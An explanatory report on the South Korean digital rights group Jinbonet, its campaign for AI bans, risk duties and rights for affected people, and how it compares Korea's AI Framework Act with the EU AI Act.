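# Jinbonet on AI and human rights: its positions, its work with Korea's human rights commission and its international ties

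## What is Jinbonet, and why did it take up AI?

Jinbonet (the Korean Progressive Network Center) is a South Korean non-governmental organisation that works on human rights in digital technology. It runs internet services for civil society groups and trade unions, and campaigns on privacy, surveillance and free speech. In recent years it has also campaigned on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly with other organisations. It wants a law that forbids some uses of AI, regulates others according to risk and gives people a remedy when an AI system harms them. Jinbonet had asked for an AI law for years, but it opposed the one that the National Assembly passed, the general AI Framework Act, which has been in force since January 2026.

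### Origins, name and partners

The movement behind Jinbonet took shape after 1990, when a soldier named Yoon Seok-yang revealed files on floppy disks that exposed military surveillance of civilians. Chang Yeo-kyeong, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights (IDR), a separate research body, tells the story in *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, an interview by the German political foundation Heinrich Böll Stiftung. The disclosure led to Korea's first lawsuit over personal data privacy, and in 1998 the Supreme Court recognised that citizens have rights over their personal information. Activists founded Jinbonet the same year. They wanted to use the new networks to connect Korean civil society with movements abroad, and to have a permanent body that would critically monitor how the technology was used.

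Jinbonet, whose name includes the Korean word for "progressive", still does both kinds of work. It belongs to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights organisations. On Jinbonet's twentieth anniversary, APC credited it with providing web hosting, email, blogs and mailing lists to hundreds of civil society groups, unions and individuals. Its campaigns have dealt with the resident registration system, the regulation of online content, CCTV and location tracking. With the law firm Jihyang, it took Facebook's misuse of personal information to a state mediation committee, and during the COVID-19 pandemic it studied how the government's epidemic measures affected privacy. APC's country page, *South Korea*, covers both. Chang also says Jinbonet's advocacy contributed to the Personal Information Protection Act of 2011, which became one of the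 few laws Korean regulators could use when AI products first caused problems.

Oh Byoung-il, Jinbonet's president since 2019, is a founding member and has worked there full time since 1998, according to the Carnegie Endowment profile *Byoung-il Oh*. His articles for APC are the fullest English account of why Jinbonet took up AI, but he writes as an advocate, and on some points he goes further than the record strictly supports.

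The organisation changed its name from the Korean Progressive Network to the Digital Justice Network in the second half of 2025. MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025), a news summary of 27 June, uses the old name when listing it among five organisations behind a joint statement. By 29 December it was signing under the new name, as it did when it and fourteen other groups issued *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* (2025). APC's member page gives both names but no date or reason for the change. Most of the organisation's documents on AI predate the change and carry the old name.

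Three partners recur in those documents: IDR, the digital information committee of MINBYUN (Lawyers for a Democratic Society), and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), a civic watchdog. IDR began in 2015 with support from Jinbonet and other civil society groups. Chang explains that many activists had come to find separate campaigns too slow for an increasingly specialised policy field. Wider coalitions form around particular events, and the fifteen signatories of December 2025 included trade unions, consumer groups and human rights educators. A position in a joint text therefore belongs to all who signed it, and an outsider can only sometimes tell which group proposed it.

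### From personal data to AI

Jinbonet came to AI largely through cases about data. Writing for APC before the April 2024 general election, Oh drew on a Jinbonet research report about AI controversies in South Korea. One concerned Lee Luda, a chatbot that appeared in December 2020 and was criticised for hate speech against women, disabled people, sexual minorities and Black people. The Personal Information Protection Commission imposed a penalty for breaches of the data protection law. In another case, the Ministry of Justice and the Ministry of Science and ICT sought to improve airport immigration checks by giving a private company the facial recognition data of 170 million Koreans and foreigners, by Oh's count, without asking for their consent.

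Other cases had more to do with market power. In 2020 the Korean Fair Trade Commission fined Naver, the country's big search company, for altering its shopping search to favour its own products. In February 2023 it fined Kakao, which runs the messenger that almost all Koreans use, for tuning its taxi dispatch algorithm to favour its own taxis.

These penalties could equally suggest that the country needed better enforcement rather than a new law, since regulators acted in the Lee Luda, Naver and Kakao cases under laws that predate any AI statute. Oh responds with the example of hiring. Public bodies and companies had quickly adopted AI recruitment tools, partly in response to scandals over corrupt hiring and partly because of the pandemic, without properly checking the tools' risks or performance. No law required anyone to test the data for bias beforehand or to keep records that would let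 someone trace a fault afterwards. This seems the better argument for a dedicated law, because a regulator can only punish what it knows about, and a rejected applicant has little chance of noticing that a scoring system was biased.

### "Permit first, regulate later"

On 17 December 2019, however, all ministries jointly released the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, with a slogan about moving from IT powerhouse to AI powerhouse. Under its "permit first, regulate later" approach ("allow first" in Oh's English), new products could enter the market by default, and the state would add rules once problems appeared. Until then, the strategy relied mainly on a code of AI ethics to guide companies in regulating themselves.

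On 24 May 2021, 120 civil society organisations answered with a declaration calling for an AI policy that ensures human rights, safety and democracy. They wanted an AI law, and they asked for four things in it:

- a national system for supervising AI;
- transparency and participation;
- assessment and control of AI's risks;
- a mechanism of redress for people whose rights AI violates.

These are headings more than legal provisions. The fullest version came later, in the *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*, an opinion on the AI bills that Jinbonet, IDR, MINBYUN's digital committee and PSPD submitted on 31 October 2024. For supervision, the four groups asked for an independent authority. For risk control, they listed separate duties for the provider, who develops and supplies a system, and the operator, who uses it in its own work or services. For example, the provider would have to keep technical documents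 and logs, and the operator would have to monitor the system and report accidents. For redress, they wanted rights for every affected person, including someone who never uses the system but whose welfare claim it decides.

Industry and the government largely won the argument for delaying AI regulation. They held that AI adoption was at an early stage, that Korean companies had to catch up with foreign competitors first, and that rules could follow gradually. According to Oh, industry and conservative media also argue that the European Union regulates AI because it has fallen behind in building it. South Korea has large technology companies to protect, and Oh concedes that public opinion strongly favours them.

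Jinbonet and its partners replied that the early stage was already over. Their 2024 opinion cited KB Kookmin Bank, which dismissed 240 call-centre workers at once after it introduced an AI service in December 2023, and an industrial robot that misidentified a worker as a box and crushed the worker to death in November 2023. Duties to assess risks and keep logs are directly relevant to the robot accident, but they would hardly have saved the call-centre jobs, which are a matter for labour law. The groups also argued that late rules hurt industry too, because if the state waits until companies have built a harmful kind of system, they will resist a ban, and those that invested in good faith will lose their money.

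### The two laws

Korean campaigners most often used the EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, for comparison. The act sorts uses of AI by the harm they can do. Its most serious category, prohibited AI, is a short list of practices, such as social scoring, that the law bans, in some cases with narrow exceptions. A company that violates a ban risks a fine of up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover.

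The next tier is high-risk AI. It covers systems that act as safety components in products such as medical devices, and systems for listed purposes in fields such as hiring, credit, education and policing. These remain legal, but the provider must manage their risks, check the training data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The operator, or "deployer" in EU terms, must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. A lower tier carries only transparency duties. Chatbot users must be able to know they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a label. Most other AI software, such as spam filters, has hardly any new obligations. General-purpose AI models can serve many different tasks, so they do not fit a scheme based on use. The EU therefore wrote separate duties for their developers, with stricter ones for the most powerful models.

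In early 2023 a National Assembly committee, in consultation with the Ministry of Science and ICT, discussed South Korea's first serious attempt at a general AI law, a bill that merged several lawmakers' proposals. By Oh's account, it adopted the principle of "permit first, regulate later". It placed no obligations on providers to control risks, set no penalties and offered nothing to people harmed by AI. Jinbonet and other digital rights groups opposed it and drafted their own bill, which they presented to a wider civil society forum on 22 November 2023. The government-backed bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024.

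The campaign made one gain in this round. The four groups wrote in October 2024 that the previous Assembly had deleted the "permit first" clause after civil society objected, but the clause returned in two of the eleven AI bills before the new Assembly that autumn. One of the two was Kim Woo-young's, which the groups praised elsewhere as the only bill to distinguish clearly between provider and operator, so lawmakers evidently did not divide into pro-rights and pro-industry camps.

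The Assembly merged 19 bills into a single text and passed it on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*). The vote came during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on 3 December, and the Assembly had impeached him on the 14th. In a later article for APC, Oh complained that the bill had gone through only two meetings of the review subcommittee and that "no lawmakers fought to protect citizens' safety and human rights". The four who voted against it or abstained may have had reasons unrelated to his, but he was clearly right that the parties did not fight over the bill.

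Oh wrote that Korean civil society wanted an AI law soon, because systems were already in use with no rules at all. Jinbonet objected to this text, not to AI legislation in general. The text had no list of prohibited AI. Oh thought its penalties were too weak and its category of "high-impact AI", the Korean counterpart of high-risk AI, was too narrow. It defined affected persons but gave them no rights. It did not require developers of general-purpose AI to disclose their training data, and a late addition exempted AI for defence and national security altogether.

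The four groups wanted a law quickly but rejected the one on offer. Two months before the vote, they had asked why anyone should hurry to make a law that would have little effect on high-risk AI. They also admitted that the duties in the bills were too vague to enforce with penalties. Their solution was to write more precise duties, with more public debate if necessary. They complained that the ministry kept saying penalties needed a social consensus, as if the other provisions did not.

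The Act devotes more articles to developing AI technology and fostering the industry than to ethics and trustworthiness. In the official English version, the chapter on the former has 17 articles and the chapter on the latter has ten (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The ethics chapter includes duties on transparency and safety and rules for high-impact AI, with an article on impact assessment. The Act has tiers roughly equivalent to the middle tiers of the European law, but it lacks the top tier.

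The same ministry administers the Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. All eleven bills of 2024 were premised on the ministry having this role, and the four groups objected to it in every one. They argued that the ministry leaned towards promoting the industry and had shown neither expertise nor interest in safety and human rights. They also argued that a committee under the president or prime minister would not change who did the actual work. Speaking for IDR in 2026, Chang made a similar criticism of the national AI strategy committee, saying that the ministry runs it almost entirely.

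The official version of the AI Basic Act lists amending acts of 1 October 2025 and 20 January 2026. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported that further provisions took effect on 21 July 2026. Under these, public bodies are to consider AI products and services first when they buy, and vulnerable groups get support in using AI. NewsTomato's *AI기본법 2막…규제 넘어 K-AI 생태계 키운다* (2026) also mentions standards for setting up AI research institutes and a certificate that gives AI suppliers advantages in public tenders. The three articles that amendments have added to the Act are all in its chapter on industry, although one, on help with the cost of using AI, also has a social purpose.

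More amendments to the AI Basic Act may follow, as lawmakers filed nine further bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Some would loosen the Act, for example by no longer requiring labels on images that AI has only retouched. Another, from Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party, would classify AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact, which Jinbonet and its three partners proposed in 2024.

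The ministry is preparing its own revision. In late March 2026 it set up a review group of about 50 people in three divisions, one for scholars and legal experts, one for industry and one for civil society. The groups that complained of exclusion in 2024 now have at least a formal channel. A smaller team began turning the discussions into draft articles in September, and the ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of the year. Lee reports that where the divisions disagree sharply, the drafters are considering two or more versions of the same article.

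## What does Jinbonet want banned or strictly regulated, and how does it use the EU AI Act?

Most of the changes Jinbonet wants in the Korean Act come from the October 2024 opinion, in which the four groups reviewed eleven bills by topic. They could cite a similar provision in the EU AI Act for most of their demands. The comparison is useful, though in places they made the European law sound stricter than it is.

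### Bans

The groups gave four examples of what the EU prohibits: social credit scores like those China has partly introduced, the face database that the American company Clearview AI built by scraping the internet, predictive policing, and real-time remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, by their face or the way they move, while the camera is running. The groups asked whether South Korea intends to allow such systems if it does not ban them. The question is partly rhetoric, since data protection law still applies to a system that no AI law bans. Their practical argument, that companies will resist a ban once they have built the product, does not depend on that rhetoric.

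Only one of the eleven bills, from Kwon Chil-seung, contained a ban. It left the list of banned systems entirely to a presidential decree, which the government can issue without a vote in the Assembly, but wrote broad exceptions into the statute. The groups wanted the statute to list the banned types and limit the exceptions for each to what was necessary, as in the EU. They argued that because the bill punished violations, the law itself should make clear what it forbids.

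The EU's bans are narrower than the groups' summary suggests. The ban on real-time identification covers police use in public places and has exceptions. Oh overstated this ban when he said that the EU "outright bans" facial recognition in public spaces, in remarks carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the predictive policing ban more exactly in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, a report by Jinbonet and IDR. They explain that the EU bans predictions based solely on a person's characteristics and requires objective, verifiable facts linked to crime.

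### Which AI counts as high-risk?

The groups thought the bills' lists of high-risk fields were much too short. They found no mention of emotion recognition, court rulings, elections, communications networks or the monitoring of students for cheating. Most bills also left out migration and asylum and covered biometric analysis only in criminal investigations. The groups wanted to add military and intelligence AI used for espionage or weapons.

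They wrote that the EU Act and the 2023 US executive order treated such fields as risky. The EU Act gives them no support on military AI, because it exempts systems used only for defence or national security. The Korean exemption is similar, according to a summary by the Taiwanese university NYCU.

The groups also wanted the law to say "high-risk AI" instead of "AI in high-risk areas", because not every system in a sensitive field is dangerous. The change would also have helped companies.

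The final Act added one of the missing fields, the assessment of pupils up to secondary school. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten fields and an open category that the government can fill by decree. One of the ten, decisions by public bodies that affect the public, might well cover an asylum decision. Chang and colleagues therefore say only that it is "unclear" whether the Act covers several of the fields on their list.

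Companies, by contrast, fear that the government will apply a vague high-impact category too widely, according to the economist Jeon Soo-bong in *AI기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (2025). A longer and more exact list in the statute would partly address both complaints.

### Duties, penalties and a supervisor

The four groups wanted separate duties for provider and operator because most of the bills used only the terms "AI businesses" and "users". If a hospital diagnosed patients with an AI system that a company had built, it was unclear whether the hospital was a business with duties or a user whom the law should protect.

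In the groups' version, the company would also have to assess whether its training data were suitable, protect the system against attack, make it accessible to disabled people and give the hospital proper information. The hospital would have to follow the instructions, manage the data it feeds in and inform the people affected. High-risk products should have an emergency stop if they need one.

The final Act distinguishes businesses that develop AI from those that offer products or services using it, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, its duties apply to both. For high-impact AI, both must manage risks, arrange human oversight, protect users, keep documents and plan how to explain results as far as is technically possible. Chang, speaking for IDR alone in January 2026, said the Act's biggest problem was that it exempts hospitals and companies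 that use AI in their own work.

For general-purpose AI, the groups wanted developers to publish an outline of their training data and explain how they handle copyright and personal data. Otherwise, people whose work or data a company has used cannot know they have grounds to complain. The groups also objected that most bills regulated only "generative" AI, since the same models can be used for predictions and decisions. The EU requires a public summary of training content. The Korean Act has no such disclosure rule, though it does have safety duties for systems trained with computing power above a set threshold.

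The groups wanted the law to punish breaches of high-risk duties directly. Chang and colleagues complain that the Act fines companies only if they disobey a corrective order from the ministry. This is true of the main duties on high-impact AI, but companies can be fined without an order for two other breaches: failing to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI, and, for foreign companies, failing to appoint a required representative in Korea. A missing label on AI-generated content leads to a corrective order first, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

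Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. The groups cited the EU's maximum for banned uses, 7% of global turnover, but its maximum for breaching high-risk duties is a fairer comparison. For a large company, that is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even €15 million is several hundred times the Korean maximum.

The demand for a supervisor independent of the science ministry is based on both the ministry's job of promoting the industry and its record. Chang and colleagues report that the ministry claimed to have revised the 2023 bill in response to civil society, but told companies in a closed meeting that it had "minimally incorporated" the opposing views.

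The four groups also feared that the industry promotion association and private ethics committees proposed in several bills would become company lobbies. They wanted public money spent on teaching people about AI and their rights instead. The Act's headings in KLRI (2026) show that it includes both bodies, as well as the AI Safety Institute, which the groups supported.

The table compares the main demands with the two laws.

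| Matter | Jinbonet and its partners | EU AI Act | Korean Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | Banned types and narrow exceptions in the statute | Short list, some with exceptions | None |
| High-risk fields | Longer list, including courts, elections, emotion recognition and military use | Most of these, but not military use | Ten fields, and others by decree |
| Duties | Separate for provider and operator | Separate | Largely the same for both kinds of AI business |
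| Penalties for breaching high-risk duties | Direct | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to 30 million won, mostly after a company ignores an order |
| General-purpose training data | Outline, with handling of copyright and personal data | Public summary and copyright policy | No disclosure duty |
| Supervisor | Independent of the science ministry | National authorities that must act independently; the Commission for general-purpose models | Science ministry |
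| Defence and national security | Covered, with special laws if necessary | Exempt | Exempt |

Chang and colleagues write that the National Intelligence Service asked for the Korean exemption in the last row. The government says that separate laws should govern the exempt systems, but no one knows when the Assembly will pass them. Chang and colleagues would have kept these systems under the Act in the meantime, citing the intelligence service's history of political interference and the army's part in the martial law of December 2024. This demand rests more on those domestic concerns than on European law.

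### The groups' own bill

Jinbonet and its allies also drafted legislation themselves. In *South Korean civic groups to draft own AI bill*, Yoo (2024) reported in July 2024 that an alliance of 14 civic groups planned to submit a new draft, following the one from 2023. According to Chang and colleagues, it was meant to prevent AI risks and set up procedures for redress. The draft never became a bill before the Assembly, but the groups submitted it as a legislative petition on 3 December 2024, 23 days before the Assembly passed its own text. The Democratic Party lawmaker Kim Nam-geun sponsored the petition. The groups hoped it could at least serve as a basis for amendments.

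### Police cameras under three sets of rules

The differences would matter for projects such as the police's "intelligent CCTV", cameras meant to identify missing children and suspects, which the National Police Agency and the science ministry announced in November 2017. Chang and colleagues put the total budget at 32.5 billion won, which paid for recognition software, wearable devices for checking identity and the police infrastructure. The developers finished testing it at the city control centre in Anyang, near Seoul, in November 2023. The police then budgeted another 750 million won to improve the technology and connect it to their national system.

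Their plan for 2024 to 2028 goes further and includes software that follows a particular person across several cameras, and models that estimate how dangerous individual stalkers and sex offenders are.

Under the EU Act, the police could not use live facial recognition to identify everyone who walks past. They could search for a missing child or a suspect in certain serious crimes if national law allowed it and a court or independent authority approved in advance, so part of the project's original purpose might still be allowed. The dangerousness scores would be illegal if they relied only on profiling. But the EU ban on live identification covers only use, so developing the software in a laboratory would remain legal. Even the European model therefore does not prevent the wasted investment in police facial recognition that the groups warned about.

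The Korean Act forbids none of this. It treats biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests as high-impact AI, so tracking a suspect would bring duties such as risk management and human oversight. A search for a missing child might not count as high-impact, because it need not involve a crime. It is also unclear how far the duties would apply to police who only operate a system supplied by someone else. The Future of Privacy Forum says the Act covers public bodies when they develop, provide or use AI "in a business-related context".

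Jinbonet and IDR would start with a ban on live identification in public. They also want an independent body, with powers set out in police law, to examine the data and algorithms of police AI from the planning stage. They note that the law behind the project currently covers only research and development, so the legal basis for using the cameras is uncertain. They also cite a February 2023 ruling by the German Constitutional Court, which struck down two state laws that let the police analyse stored personal data almost without limits. That ruling is more directly relevant to the Korean police's plans to pool data than the EU AI Act is. Jinbonet and IDR base their case against the cameras on plans, budgets and a trial rather than on proven misuse.

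### The airport data

A list of bans would not cover everything that happened in the airport facial recognition case. Between April 2019 and October 2021, the Ministry of Justice gave 12 companies immigration data for training, including photographs, passport numbers, nationality, birth year and gender. Oh counted 170 million people, but Chang and colleagues describe about 170 million records, which the project filtered from 320 million. About 57.6 million of the 170 million records concerned Korean citizens. That is more than South Korea's population of about 52 million, so many travellers must have been counted more than once.

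The dispute was about the Immigration Act, which allows officials to use biometric data for entry and departure inspections. The Personal Information Protection Commission accepted the Act as a legal basis and fined the ministry just 1 million won, for late notice that it had outsourced the processing. Jinbonet and IDR argue that the Act lets officials compare a traveller with that traveller's own record, but not train software to pick a face out of a crowd.

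The ministry destroyed the data before people could check whether it had used theirs. A constitutional complaint that civil society groups filed in July 2022 was still pending in December 2024. The EU ban on scraping facial images would not have applied, since the state already held these photographs. A ban on live identification could have stopped the finished system, but data protection law governed the transfer of the data.

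### The case against stricter rules

According to Chang and colleagues, besides making its general case for delay, the government opposed bans on the grounds that no country outside the EU had adopted them and that they could hold back the industry.

International competition has since strengthened the government's position. Jeon points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a powerful model cheaply, that the Trump administration revoked the 2023 executive order, and that some EU countries have moved towards promoting the industry. In its AI action plan for 2026–2028, the government aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and lists regulatory reform as one of twelve strategic fields.

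Other critics object to the design of the law. The American think tank ITIF argues in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) that broad definitions and blunt triggers could direct oversight at the wrong systems. It wants the Act to cover only AI that creates new governance problems. At the Assembly's hearing in September 2024, the law professor Choi Kyung-jin asked for special exceptions to speed up innovation (The Asia Business Daily, *Special Measures Needed Such as Personal Data Regulation Sandbox*). *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) notes that the United States and other leading innovators have mostly regulated AI by sector or context, not through one general law.

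Jinbonet responds to the competition argument partly by saying that the industry did not need this law to get help. The four groups pointed out that an existing statute already allowed the state to support new technology, and that the science ministry had budgeted about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025. Oh wrote for APC that if Korea has a "golden opportunity" to develop AI, as companies often say, it also has one to set up proper oversight, and it could miss that too. He sees the Korean law as part of a global "race to the bottom".

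Neither side has estimated the cost of a ban. The bans the groups propose would probably affect few ordinary commercial products, since hardly any company sells social scoring. Live facial recognition is an exception because the state has paid for its development. The industry has a better case against the duties for high-risk AI, which would apply to many more companies and are expensive to follow because their wording is vague.

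### How good a benchmark is the EU?

Oh has reservations about the European model. In his earlier article for APC, he called the EU's late-2023 compromise "a step backward" from what European civil society and the European Parliament had wanted. He also wrote that a Korean law must account for the country's different legal system and social conditions.

In Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, European groups had complained about AI that predicts crime, reads emotions or helps states violate the right to claim asylum. The final EU Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions, and treats most migration systems as high-risk instead of banning them. If Korea copied the Act exactly, Jinbonet would still not get what it wants on military AI. The American half of the 2024 comparison is much weaker now because the executive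 order that the groups cited is no longer in force.

Jinbonet compares Korea's law with EU rules that were only partly in force when the Korean Act took effect in January 2026. The EU's bans had applied since February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, but its high-risk duties, which are stricter than Korea's, did not yet apply. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed postponing them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing.

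They came without fines at first, though, because the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year, in which it would help companies comply. Companies must still follow the rules during this time, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, and the Act allows the ministry to investigate and order corrections. But a company that fails to tell users about its AI, one of the few breaches the Act punishes directly, will not be fined until at least 22 January 2027.

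## What rights should people have when AI affects them?

Most of the 2024 bills defined a user as anyone who receives an AI product or service. In the example of the hospital that uses a company's AI, the hospital is a user, but the patient receives only a diagnosis and so may have no legal standing. The four groups therefore wanted the law to protect anyone affected by an AI system, whether or not they use it. A welfare claimant is in the same position as the patient, and a suspect whom the police profile with AI may not even know about it.

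The final Act defines affected persons as people whose life, physical safety or basic rights are significantly affected by an AI product or service. In *The Rights of the "Affected person"* (2026), an interview by Kim Seong-yi about IDR's work, Chang contrasted the term with "victim", the usual term in damages law. A victim has to prove that the AI caused the harm, which is very hard, but people can count as affected before any harm occurs.

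### Five rights

The October 2024 opinion discusses five rights:

- **Notice:** people learn that high-risk AI is involved and what rights they have.
- **Explanation:** they can ask how the AI reached its result.
- **Objection or refusal:** they can contest the result, or ask not to be subject to the AI.
- **Records:** they can request the relevant material, and ask for an order if the company refuses.
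- **Complaint:** they can take the harm to an authority.

The first four rights come from Article 21 of a bill by the lawmaker Hwang Hee, the only one of the eleven bills to include such rights. The bill gave them to "users" of high-risk AI, and the groups doubted that this term would cover someone whose welfare claim is assessed by an AI system. They added the right to complain, citing Article 85 of the EU AI Act, which lets people report violations to a market surveillance authority. They also cited Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI.

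The EU Act gives people no general right to object to an AI decision or refuse it, so the groups relied on an American rule for AI in federal agencies, made under the 2023 executive order. That rule provided for human review and appeals, and let people opt out where possible. The groups did not settle in their opinion how such rights would work in Korea, such as how soon a company must answer or who decides the claim of someone who refuses the AI.

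### What Korean law already provided

People in Korea had some of these rights before the country had an AI law. Under Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, they can demand an explanation of any decision a fully automated system makes by processing their personal data. If the decision significantly affects their rights or obligations, they can also refuse it. The legal publisher Chambers gives lending and employment as examples. But the right to refuse has wide exceptions, including decisions based on the person's consent or needed for a contract.

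Article 37-2 does not cover "automatic dispositions", which are decisions that a public authority makes by a fully automated system under Article 20 of the General Act on Public Administration. Article 20 allows these only where a statute provides for them and the authority has no discretion. Chang and colleagues explain that lawmakers reportedly left them out because people can already challenge official decisions under the general laws on administrative procedure and litigation.

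In late 2024 the exclusion had little practical effect because only the law on imported food allowed automatic dispositions, which were used to accept import declarations. Article 37-2 still covers other automated decisions by public bodies. Under separate guidelines for online government services, agencies should "strive" to guarantee that people can get an explanation, object and refuse, but the guidelines do not apply to AI that officials use internally.

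### What the AI Framework Act added

Article 3 of the AI Framework Act states the principle that affected persons should receive clear and meaningful explanations of AI decisions, as far as is technically and reasonably feasible. The Act also lets them report violations and file complaints. Chang and colleagues list both as improvements on the government-backed bill but conclude that the Act lacks provisions on affected persons' rights and remedies.

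Article 3 does not specify who must provide the explanation. Article 34 requires AI businesses to make and carry out a plan for explaining the results of high-impact AI, the main criteria behind them and an outline of the training data. Under Article 27 of the final enforcement decree, reproduced in the ministry's guideline on operators' duties, businesses must publish the main points of the plan at their premises or online, except for trade secrets. Article 34 does not entitle a patient to an explanation of a particular diagnosis, so a patient could read the published plan without learning why the system missed a tumour.

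If a company refuses to explain, the patient can complain to the science ministry, which can investigate and order the company to correct a violation. Park says that during the current grace period the ministry investigates only serious matters, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Even if the ministry found a violation, the hospital would not have to reconsider the diagnosis. Because the Act has a complaint procedure, "lacks remedies" is slightly too strong, but the Act gives affected people no enforceable right to an explanation and no right to have a decision reviewed.

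The notice requirement is even weaker, because Article 31 obliges businesses to tell users about high-impact AI, but not affected persons. Under the decree, businesses can give notice with a line in the contract or the user manual, and a patient is unlikely to see either. Park, who opposes an EU-style general law for Korea, concludes that the Act protects affected persons only through its rule on impact assessment, which merely requires businesses to make an effort to carry one out.

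### A refused welfare claim

Chang and colleagues describe a case from Serbia documented by Amnesty International. A woman lost her benefits because the authorities counted donations for her daughter's funeral, worth about €170, as regular income. Social workers could not tell people why their benefits had stopped. The table shows what a claimant in her position could rely on in Korea if a computer alone refused the claim, and if an official refused it on the basis of an AI score. It includes the EU Act for comparison.

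| Law or proposal | Fully automated refusal | Official relies on an AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Article 37-2, data protection law | Nothing if it is an automatic disposition; otherwise explanation and sometimes refusal | Nothing |
| General administrative law | Reasons, appeal and lawsuit | Reasons, appeal and lawsuit |
| AI Framework Act | Principle of explanation; complaint if the supplier breaches its duties | Principle of explanation; probably no high-impact duties for the supplier |
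| EU AI Act | Notice, explanation from the agency, complaint | Notice, explanation from the agency, complaint |
| Jinbonet and its partners | All five rights | All five rights |

A fully automated refusal would first need a basis in welfare law. If the law let officials disregard a one-off gift at their discretion, Article 20 would not allow a computer to decide alone. If the law left no discretion, the claimant could not use Article 37-2 but could appeal under administrative law. An appeal might be enough if the agency mentioned the donations in its reasons, because the claimant could then show what the money was for.

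The second version is worse for the claimant. Article 37-2 no longer applies, because a person made the decision. The claimant can still appeal, but the official may only be able to say that the score was low. The AI Framework Act might not help either, even though it lists public decisions on eligibility as a high-impact use. Park reports that the ministry's guideline on high-impact uses narrowed this entry to certain fully automated public services. The ministry has said that few uses other than highly autonomous vehicles currently qualify as high-impact.

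Human involvement does not necessarily make a decision safer. Chang and colleagues note that Serbia's system was not fully automated, because social workers had to review the data. They also cite COMPAS, a risk assessment tool in American courts. Judges reviewed its results but could simply follow them. The more an official trusts the score, the more the decision resembles an automated one, but the claimant still does not get the rights that Korean data protection law grants for fully automated decisions. The EU's right to an explanation, which does not depend on full automation, is the part of the European model that would help the claimant most.

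### Recruitment, and who counts as a "user"

Job applicants face the same problem. Chang describes a case in which someone asked a public body why its AI recruitment tool had rejected a candidate. The body replied that it had bought the tool from a company, which had given the candidate a B grade. If the tool had rejected the candidate entirely by itself, Article 37-2 would have entitled the candidate to an explanation. An employer can avoid this obligation by having a recruiter make the final decision. Under the ministry's guideline, too, only fully automated hiring counts as high-impact.

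There is also a dispute about whether the employer has any duties under the AI Framework Act. In Park's example, a developer builds a hiring system, a startup resells it and a company uses it to assess an applicant. Under the EU Act, both the developer and the hiring company have duties that protect the applicant. Under the Korean ministry's interpretation, the developer and the startup are AI businesses that must protect the hiring company as a user, while the applicant is only an affected person. By the same reasoning, the protected party is a hospital rather than its patients.

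Chang blames the ministry's subordinate rules for this, and calls it the biggest difference from EU law. Article 27 of the final decree sets duties for "AI businesses", which the Act defines to include those that use a developer's AI to provide AI products or services. The article does not say that hospitals or employers are users. The exclusion comes from the ministry's guideline on high-impact AI, which, Park explains, does not count organisations that use AI only for their own work as AI businesses. Under the decree, a reseller does not have to repeat the required measures on risk, explanation and user protection if the developer has already taken them, unless the reseller significantly changes the system.

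The ministry adopted this reading because it feared burdening every industry. That concern is reasonable for technical duties, since a small clinic can hardly inspect a diagnostic model's training data. But only the clinic knows how much weight its doctor gave to the model's result. The developer usually has no contact with the patient, so it cannot explain or correct the doctor's decision.

The ministry's guidance is not entirely consistent. In its guideline on operators' duties, it advises businesses to consider affected persons when they plan user protection. It also says users should be able to object to a result and have a human expert review it. For a hiring tool, that could mean the employer, but not the applicant, can contest the applicant's score. The guideline also includes a question from a business that bought a system and "simply" operates it. The ministry answers that businesses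 using AI need a risk plan too, which makes it harder to tell who is exempt.

None of this binds the courts, so a rejected applicant or an injured patient might still persuade a court that the Act gives duties to those who use AI in their work, which Park argues is the more natural reading. The guidance can also change quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026) records a revision of the high-impact guideline on 29 January, a week after the version that Park analyses.

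Some critics of the current arrangement want less regulation. The technology industry association CCIA (2025) asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers and deployers, and to define users as the people who finally receive an AI product or service, not as companies that build AI into their own services. This would be closer to Jinbonet's position but would still leave out people who receive no service, such as rejected applicants. The presidential AI strategy council's action plan also calls for amendments to the Act, and Park expects the amendments to address how the Act divides responsibility. An amendment would give applicants and patients more certainty than a court's interpretation of the current text.

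### When a model cannot be explained

Even developers cannot fully explain how some of their AI models work. Chang recalls a Google representative telling a 2019 conference organised by Seoul National University that anyone who wants an accurate cancer diagnosis tool must give up transparency. Chang says companies have repeatedly made this argument, including against the EU Act. Article 34 makes allowance for this argument with the words "technically feasible".

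The four groups objected to this limit when it appeared in the 2024 bills. They argued that nobody should be able to use an unexplainable system for an important decision without being accountable for the result. The limit also has a perverse effect, because a company that chooses a more opaque model may owe less of an explanation.

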